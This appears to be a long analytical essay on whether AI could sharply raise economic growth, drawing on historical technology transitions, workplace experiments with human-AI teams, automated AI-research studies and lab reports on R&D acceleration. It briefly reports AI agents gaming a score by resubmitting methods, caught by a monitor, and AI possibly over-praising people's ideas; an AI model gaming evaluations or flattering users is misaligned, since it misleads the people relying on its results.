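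AI could reduce the economy's dependence on labour in the same way, and the effect would be larger because labour earns about two thirds of income. There is little sign of this yet, since labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour may also be harder to replace than farmland because it has a much wider variety of uses.

The comparison also fails because, as *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out, people could turn to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but AGI could do that work too. Human labour might then stop limiting growth, though workers wouldn't necessarily benefit. Kishtainy, citing Robert Allen, notes that even in Britain, output per worker rose for decades before real wages began to keep pace in the mid-nineteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the wage stagnation to rapid population growth. If they are right, AI workers could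 put much more pressure on wages, because their numbers could grow far faster than the British population did.

### Electric power

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the benefit came about 35 years later. Steam engines still provided around 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900, according to Devine (1983). By 1929 electric motors provided about 78 percent. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

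Part of the delay came from the way factories were laid out for steam. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used one motor for each group of machines, because it didn't pay to replace a factory that still worked. Power was also expensive. Its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by about 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920.

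When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also change one department without stopping the others. Evidence from individual factories supports this account. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't, with mixed effects on workers.

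Electricity probably doesn't explain the whole surge. Manufacturing TFP rose by 76 percent in the 1920s, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80. If electric factories had had no advantage in 1919 and produced 80 percent of output in 1929, they would have needed 54 percent less labour and capital per unit of output than other factories to account for the full gain. David and Wright also credit both new methods, such as Henry Ford's assembly line, and the rising cost of labour. After mass immigration from Europe ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

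TFP across the private economy rose by 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year, so growth was far from explosive even in the best decade of electrification. But electric motors replaced engines and shafts, not the people who ran the machines. The episode is therefore better evidence about how slowly firms reorganise than about how much AGI could add to growth.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

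In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers were still a small part of business equipment then. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that they provided 0.6 percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 5 percent in 1985 and 14 percent in 1990. From the mid-1990s until about 2004, output per hour grew by between 2.5 and 3 percent a year, up from about 1.5 percent. Its growth then slowed again.

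Paul David had compared computers with electric motors in 1990 and argued that it was too early to be disappointed. Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a share $c$, and firms that produce a share $f$ of output have adopted it. Adoption then raises productivity at the rate

$$\frac{c\,\dot f}{1-cf}$$

where $\dot f$ is the increase in $f$ over a year. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the method saves 40 percent and $\dot f = 0.2f(1-f)$, productivity grows by 0.75 percent a year when a tenth of the economy has adopted it, 2.5 percent when half has, and 1.1 percent when nine tenths has. Weak productivity growth early on therefore shows little about the eventual effect, although a technology that never amounted to much would look the same.

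In their work on the productivity J-curve, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms must redesign jobs, retrain staff and develop new products to use a major new technology. Much of this work is an investment, but national statistics don't count what it produces as output, which makes productivity harder to measure.

A hypothetical company has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI, and measured output falls to 90. Once they return to their old jobs, the company produces 120. Productivity appears to have risen by a third from its low point, but it is only 20 percent higher than at the start, and part of that gain is the return on an investment left out of the statistics. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that counting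 such investments in computer hardware and software would have made the level of American TFP about 16 percent higher in 2017.

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has now passed the low point. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. He relied on revised figures showing that employers added only 181,000 jobs that year while output kept growing. But Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation.

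One good year is weak evidence of a J-curve. Brynjolfsson partly acknowledged this when he said that confirmation would take several more periods of growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put TFP growth in 2025 at 0.8 percent, the same as the average since 1987. The J-curve is also hard to disprove in its early stages, because supporters can interpret low productivity growth as a sign of investment and high growth as the result of it.

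### American mobilisation, 1940–1944

The American economy grew by 77 percent between 1940 and 1944, or about 15 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Military aircraft production rose from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, but it grew by only about 12 percent in the last of those years.

Much of this growth came from putting idle people and factories to work after the Depression. Unemployment fell from nearly 15 percent in 1940 to just over 1 percent in 1944. The number of people in civilian jobs or the armed forces rose from about 48 million to 65 million, and many of them worked longer hours. For the war, the government bought about two fifths of everything the economy produced, and it stopped civilian car production so the factories could make weapons. Idle capacity could be put to work only once, so growth ended as it ran out, and output fell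 by more than 10 percent in 1946 as military spending collapsed.

GDP probably exaggerates how well the wartime economy did. The economist Robert Higgs has argued that the usual figures mean little when the government sets prices and buys so much of the output. Alexander Field found that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948. Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products, and shortages often interrupted production.

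AGI would resemble mobilisation in that a large new workforce would become available quickly. But many of the Americans who found work in 1940 could use idle factories, whereas millions of robots would need new ones. The aircraft figures offer more support for Binder's estimates of how fast industry could multiply, since they show that one industry can grow sixteenfold in four years, even with human workers, when a government gives it priority over nearly everything else. They are not evidence that the mines, power plants and machine-tool factories behind it could all grow as fast.

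### East Asian catch-up

Several East Asian economies have grown almost that fast for much longer. Maddison's figures show Japan growing by 9.3 percent a year between 1950 and 1973. China's official statistics show growth of nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, although Maddison's estimate for the first 25 of those years was about 8 percent. An economy that grows 10 percent a year for thirty years becomes 17 times as large.

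These countries could adopt technology that richer ones had already developed, as Broadberry also says of the countries that caught up with Britain after 1870. They could also move people into more productive work. In West Germany, for example, agriculture's share of employment fell from 24 to 7 percent between 1950 and 1973, while output per worker in the whole economy rose from 74 to 114 percent of the British level.

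Suppose 70 percent of a country's workers are on farms, where each produces 1 unit a year, and the rest are in factories, where each produces 5. If 2 percent of the workforce moves from farms to factories every year, the move initially adds 3.6 percent a year to output. Once only 10 percent of workers remain on farms, it adds 1.7 percent, and five years later no farm workers are left to move.

In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Paul Krugman argued that Singapore's growth of 8.5 percent a year between 1966 and 1990 came almost entirely from more workers, education and equipment. The employed share of the population rose from 27 to 51 percent, and investment rose from 11 to more than 40 percent of output. Krugman pointed out that neither increase could be repeated on the same scale, since the employed share, for example, could not double again.

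AGI would remove this limit, since firms could keep building workers. Singapore's experience also makes the high saving rates in some AI growth models look less far-fetched, at least in a country whose government strongly encourages saving. The comparison is weaker for technology, because an economy already using the best available methods would have to invent better ones instead of copying them from abroad. Poorer countries would still have plenty to copy, and AI engineers and managers might help them do it faster.

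### How fast AI will spread

Steam took about 60 years from Watt's patent to have a large effect, electricity about 35 from the first factory motors, and computers about 25 from the first microprocessor in 1971. Kishtainy suggests that AI might raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, but the apparent trend towards faster adoption depends on when we start counting. Computers took longer than electricity if we count from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s.

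The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they divide the process into four steps: developers improve a model's abilities, developers turn those abilities into useful products, users learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. More capable AI speeds up the first step but doesn't remove the obstacles in the others. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly or starts to improve its own design.

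The need for real-world use may also limit how fast AI improves. *Lab vs. Life* examines the argument that each generation of AI has to be in wide use before developers can learn enough to build the next. It notes the possible reply that developers can improve some skills, such as programming, in the laboratory, and that an AI extremely good at those skills might learn other work without much feedback.

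Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more direct reason to expect rapid adoption in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that firms have to do a lot of tedious work to fit today's AI into their operations, but could hire an AI "drop-in remote worker" much as they hire a person. It would read the company's documents, use the same software as its colleagues and ask questions when something was unclear. AI engineers could perhaps also reorganize a workplace to make better use of AI, as human engineers had to redesign factories to make better use of electric motors.

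Employers absorb new workers quickly. American firms hire about 5 million people a month, or 60 million a year, which is more than a third of the workforce. Most of them replace someone who left, but firms can still train and supervise newcomers on this scale without redesigning their buildings. Once AI can do whole office jobs, firms could adopt it much faster than they adopted electricity. AI can't yet do whole jobs reliably, as Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work showed.

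Some obstacles would remain even then. If the law requires a doctor to prescribe drugs, a hospital can't let an AI do it, even if the AI is capable. A bank may be reluctant to give thousands of AI workers access to customers' accounts before it knows who would pay for their mistakes. AI lawyers could draft new rules in an afternoon, but legislators would still have to agree on them. New companies built around AI could avoid old software and habits, but they would face the same laws and need time to win customers.

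Surveys show that people have taken up AI quickly but use it for only a small part of their work. *AI as Normal Technology* cites 2024 figures showing that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By August 2025, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 percent of adults used it and that it was involved in 5.7 percent of working hours. By comparison, only about 20 percent of people used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. These figures for AI use predate the AI agents of 2026, so current use is probably higher.

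They also describe AI as a tool, which makes them an uncertain guide to how fast AGI would spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could arrive gradually and still be fundamentally different from earlier technologies. The effect on growth depends on both the size of the gain and the speed of adoption. If AGI made the economy ten times as large over 30 years, roughly the time it took to electrify factories, growth would average 8 percent a year from that alone. If it took ten years, growth would average 26 percent a year.

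## Experiments with human-AI teams and with AI researchers

How fast AI spreads matters only if it raises output where people use it. Experiments can measure this directly by giving AI to randomly chosen participants and comparing their work with that of the other participants. The two largest experiments on workplace teams used AI models from 2024. By 2026, researchers were also testing whether AI could do research with little or no human help.

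### One person with AI compared with two people

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2024 in which 2,234 people made online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked with a randomly assigned partner, either another person or an AI agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both kinds of partner could chat, write text and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, but only people could submit ads. The teams made 11,024 ads in 40-minute sessions. People with an AI partner made 50 percent more ads each than people with a human partner.

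The totals imply that a human partner still contributed more than the AI did, since one person with AI made about 5.8 ads and two people together made about 7.7. The 50 percent difference in ads per person is hard to interpret because nobody in the experiment worked alone. If a person alone would also have made 5.8 ads, the AI added no ads, and the difference comes entirely from the time two people spend coordinating. Human partners both had to approve each ad before submitting it, so coordination probably explains at least part of the difference.

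A separate group of people rated the ads on a seven-point scale, scoring the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. They found no clear difference between the two kinds of team in how often people clicked or what each click cost. The data are consistent with a difference in click rate of up to about 6 percent in either direction.

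*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a trial in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Half of each group could use a tool that ran on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the last workshop. Experts then scored the solutions without knowing who had used AI.

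| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Chance of a top-tenth solution |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations means that the average solution was better than about 64 percent of those by people working alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, using half the labour. Giving AI to a pair raised quality by only 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

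Dell'Acqua and colleagues see the high share of top solutions from pairs with AI as a sign that human teamwork and AI strengthen each other. But two people working separately with AI would submit two solutions instead of one. If each solution has a 7.7 percent chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one does is 14.8 percent, almost the same as for a pair with AI. The company would still have to recognise the better of the two.

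AI also helped least with recognising good ideas. Each person or pair first wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people using AI, alone or in pairs, did so about 37 percent of the time. Choosing at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may have praised ideas too readily, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't developed them alone. The final solutions were still better with AI because the initial five ideas were better.

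AI also helped people work outside their specialty. When working alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. Among employees who rarely developed new products, AI raised quality by 0.32 standard deviations, while a human partner made almost no difference. These results give some support to the idea that AI could raise growth by making better use of people's talents, though they come from one day's work at one company.

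### Why a team can do worse than its better member

A human-AI team that outperforms a person may still do worse than the AI alone. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and compared each human-AI combination with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. According to the summary in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), the combinations did worse on average but better at creating content. Ju and Aral note that the combinations in the review still outperformed people alone.

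Both results can be true because people have to decide when to trust the AI. Suppose a doctor answers 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 percent of the questions. If the doctor settles 60 percent of those disagreements correctly, the team gets 83 percent of all the questions right, which is better than the doctor but worse than the AI.

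To do better than the AI, the doctor would have to settle more than 79 percent of the disagreements correctly. If the AI improved to 99 percent, the doctor would have to settle about 98 percent correctly. Better AI can therefore leave people with less to contribute as checkers, even if their skills don't decline.

Creating content is different because a person can use part of the AI's work instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. They can keep its headline, replace its picture and add a fact it didn't have. In the advertising experiment, the AI's strength was text and people's was images, so combining the best of each could have produced better ads than either kind of team made on average.

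The review covers AI from 2024 and earlier, and newer trials haven't settled whether its result still holds. Neither the advertising experiment nor the Procter & Gamble trial measured what AI could do alone. Farach and colleagues tested different ways of working with Microsoft's Copilot among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. They let some pairs work however they liked and told others to discuss a plan aloud and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The pairs told to use this method produced fewer and worse documents. However, they all worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, and many couldn't connect with their partners. Only 37 of the 165 participants whose behaviour the researchers could classify used the method as intended, so the results show little about whether it would work under better conditions.

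### When AI makes everyone's work more alike

Human-AI teams in the advertising experiment also wrote ads that were more alike than those of human pairs. Ju and Aral converted each ad's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the average ad made by the same kind of team. The average distance was about 0.3 for human pairs and about 0.09 lower for human-AI teams. Among people with an AI partner, those who left more of the writing to it produced ads closer to the average.

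In the Procter & Gamble trial, the gap in quality between the best and worst of each group's five ideas was about the same with and without AI. But ideas that differ in quality can still be similar. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a finding by Hao and colleagues that scientific research using AI produced three times as many papers, with 5 percent less diversity in topics.

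Similarity does more harm in research than in advertising. Two companies can both profit from similar ads, but making the same discovery a second time adds nothing to knowledge. For example, if 100 researchers each choose at random from 1,000 promising projects, they will cover about 95 different ones. If AI narrows their choice to the same 100 projects, they will cover only about 63. Even if AI also let them complete 50 percent more projects, they would cover only about 78.

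That is a much greater loss of variety than anyone has measured. With three times as many projects and only 5 percent fewer to choose from, the same researchers would cover about 257. Greater productivity can therefore easily outweigh a small loss of diversity. The loss could be serious if millions of copies of one AI model did most of the research and tended to have the same ideas. This would lower $\lambda$, the exponent in the idea production function that measures how well researchers work in parallel.

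### Scientists who get help from AI

The largest experiment on AI and scientists tested whether AI criticism would lead scientists to revise their papers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, studied 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). In June and August 2024, they randomly chose about half the papers, emailed AI-generated feedback to the authors they could contact, and sent nothing about the other papers.

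The feedback raised the number of revisions over the next month by 12.55 percent. But few authors revise a paper in any given month, so this was only one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 80 across the 15,542 papers that received feedback.

The average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. But any email about a paper might have reminded its authors to revise it. Wang and colleagues argue against this explanation because authors who got the feedback also used AI slightly more in later papers, though an email about AI could have had that effect too. The increase in revisions was clearest among early-career researchers and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the revisions led to better science.

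More capable AI can create a different problem by producing material faster than people can check it. For *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce a paper, with access to tools such as Claude Code and ChatGPT. All three teams said they had this problem. Observers recorded 33 uses of AI but could see what the team decided about the output in only six cases. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, where a mistake would have been impossible to fix in time.

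The researchers also worked with AI privately, which made it harder to combine their results. One said AI was "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". All of the teams wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and none asked for a better model.

The sprint had no comparison team without AI, and any group might struggle to write a paper in 100 minutes. Sankaran and Banerjee therefore present it as a source of hypotheses, not as proof that AI harms teamwork. The sprint still illustrates the earlier argument that if every result needs a person's approval, output depends on how quickly people can check it. An automated system given the same problem finished a full draft without human help, but nobody independently scored its draft or the teams' work.

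### AI researchers working alone

AI has done best at research when a computer could score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deception and flattering users. Five AI agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had not seen.

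For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each agent, the model fees for that time were about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The fees don't include the cost of the chips on which the agents trained the models.

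The comparison favours the AI because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. The agents also tried about 150 methods per problem, while people proposed about four. Even if the quality of both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. But AI's ability to make many attempts easily is a real advantage in research, and it would remain in a fairer test of people's ideas.

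Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human researcher's idea to start from, but these agents did no better than those that chose their own direction. This is a more recent example of people adding little to what AI could do alone, though only at the start of a project. People had still chosen the problems and tests, and a monitoring system was needed to catch cheating, which it found in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for instance, resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

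The same AI model did much worse on research that can't be judged by a simple score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus chips for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the results on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other's a 1, both clear rejections.

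The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed computer problems and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. They were weaker at judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data, then concluded that no method of that kind could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new.

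Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results. The team also included Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so those problems weren't specific to one model.

However, a measurable goal isn't always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved only 15 percent of that method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. But the human method was a published success, and many human teams starting from the same point might also have missed it.

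Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, which people had cut from 3,290 to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 got much closer to that record than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models fell below the target on a separate test of 25 machine-learning problems, in which agents had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

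Acceptance by a conference can make research by AI systems look more advanced than it is. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that wrote a paper good enough to pass the first round of review at a workshop. But the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues add that only one of the system's three papers under review scored above the acceptance threshold.

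These experiments all concern AI research. They suggest that AI can already speed up research that consists of many measurable attempts, but they give much less reason to expect that it can choose important questions or recognise when a whole approach has failed. AI has made more original contributions in mathematics, where a computer can often check a proof.

### From a faster task to a larger economy

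A 50 percent gain on one task would raise the output of the whole economy by much less. Suppose AI raised output by 50 percent in every hour that people use it. If they used it for 5.7 percent of working hours, as in August 2025, labour as a whole would be about 2.9 percent more productive. Since labour earns two thirds of income, GDP would get a one-time increase of about 1.9 percent, roughly one ordinary year's growth.

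The table shows what happens as AI speeds up more of people's work, assuming that every task remains necessary, that people move from the faster tasks to the slower ones, and that the amount of machinery stays the same.

| Share of work AI speeds up | How much faster | Size of the economy (before AI = 1) | Extra growth per year if it takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 1.02 | 0.2 points |
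| 50% | 1.5 times | 1.13 | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.49 | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.03 | 11.7 points |

Once AI makes half of all work ten times as fast, using it to speed up other tasks matters more than speeding up the same ones further. Even if AI did that half instantly, the economy would grow to only 1.59 times its original size. Most experiments test a single task, so they can't show how many other tasks AI could speed up.

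Producing more also doesn't always create proportionally more value. The human-AI teams made more ads per person, but companies may not need 50 percent more ads, and some ads mainly win customers from competitors. Procter & Gamble still has to turn a promising idea into a product it can make and sell. If developing ideas makes up 5 percent of a product's cost, halving the labour involved saves at most 2.5 percent. A better idea could be worth much more than that, but the trial ended before any product reached a shop.

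Checking the AI's work can also use up some of the time saved. If AI cuts the time to draft a report from ten hours to five but someone needs three hours to check it, the saving is 20 percent instead of 50.

Reliability is especially important in long projects. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI can automate each one. Suppose a project needs sixty steps and a serious mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would finish only about 5 percent of projects. At 99 percent, it would finish about 55 percent. A modest improvement in the AI, or a person who catches a few of its mistakes, could therefore make many more projects succeed.

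Gains in research affect the economy indirectly. METR (2026) distinguishes AI's contribution to the inputs of AI research from faster progress in what AI can do. Researchers might write code twice as fast without making discoveries twice as fast. Even faster progress wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because human researchers and additional computing power contribute too.

A one-time rise in researchers' productivity would speed up growth only for a while, as would a one-time increase in their number. Based on the values that fit the American economy, if AI made every researcher 50 percent more productive, technology would be about 4 percent more advanced after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and eventually 14 percent more advanced.

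The experiments could also underestimate AI's effect. Most people in the Procter & Gamble trial had little experience with AI, and today's models are much more capable than those of 2024. A one-day trial can't show what a company might achieve by redesigning its work around AI, as factories eventually did with electric motors.

Experiments with human-AI teams measure how much each person can produce, but in the economic models that predict the fastest growth, firms can add AI workers without adding people. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study are closer to those AI workers, because a laboratory could run a thousand of them if it had enough chips. But it would also need a thousand useful problems with reliable tests, and people had to choose and validate the tests for the study's ten problems.

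## What laboratories, science and national accounts show so far

Experiments last hours or weeks, but AI companies have now used their own models long enough to compare progress across years. If AI is starting to speed up growth, the signs should appear first in AI research, then in other sciences, and last in GDP, and so far the evidence gets weaker in that order.

### Speed inside AI companies

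AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent more recently, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. People review all of it. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Argon model scored above the trend, but Google credited that to more computing power and organisational investment.

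People still steer the AI on 88 percent of changes, which helps explain how AI can write most of the code without research going much faster. If the other 12 percent took no human time and the steered changes took as long as before, the same staff could make only 14 percent more changes. The steered changes presumably take less time too, since steering an AI is usually quicker than writing the code, and the size of that saving matters more than the 88 percent figure.

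In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule. But AI could be a major factor in every new model without accelerating progress. If AI research got 40 percent harder every year while the staff grew by 10 percent, for example, AI would have to raise each researcher's output by about 27 percent a year just to keep progress steady.

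There is stronger evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Staff from METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

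METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI sped it up by a further factor of roughly 1.6.

The estimate could easily be too high. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to AI research speeding up further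 over the next year.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August document that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

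### From more code to more research

Anthropic also reported that its staff were producing about eight times as much code as before AI agents. METR (2026) published a calculation by Thomas Kwa of what this implies for research. If researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on coding before AI, and now produce $M$ times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of

$$M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

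when coding took half their time. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, but the answer barely depends on it. With an elasticity of 0.5 the factor is 2.7, and with an elasticity of 2 it is 2.9. If code were a poor substitute for everything else, researchers would have had little reason to write eight times as much of it, so the eightfold increase itself rules out the most pessimistic cases.

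The answer depends much more on the other two numbers. If coding took only a quarter of researchers' time, the factor falls to 1.7. If half of the new code is padding or belongs to abandoned projects, it falls to 2. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept the calculation. A reader replied that a team can test more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but good ideas still turn up about as often as before.

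If each researcher really did accomplish 2.8 times as much while AI progressed only 1.6 times as fast, that would fit the view that AI research also depends on chips for experiments, which better coding doesn't supply.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help.

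| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

An agent that fails most of the time can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 13 percent, trying the agent first takes 6.2 hours on average, slightly longer than working without it. At 35 percent it takes 4.9 hours, a saving of 18 percent. Agents could therefore have gone from useless to worthwhile for such tasks in seven months, although the saving is still small compared with the rise in their use.

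OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, measured by what it would cost at the prices OpenAI charges customers (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). OpenAI's research division also runs agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this counts running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. Both figures rise even when agents are working on approaches that fail.

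OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers. It also says the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

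### Proofs and broken codes

AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In February 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni) described a Google model that was solving professional research problems under the direction of expert mathematicians and scientists. By autumn, AI was answering questions that specialists had been unable to settle for decades.

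On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns large sets of constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell whether some choice of values satisfies nearly all the constraints or every choice fails nearly all of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

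The proof also sets limits for more practical problems. One is splitting a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory (L = BPL).

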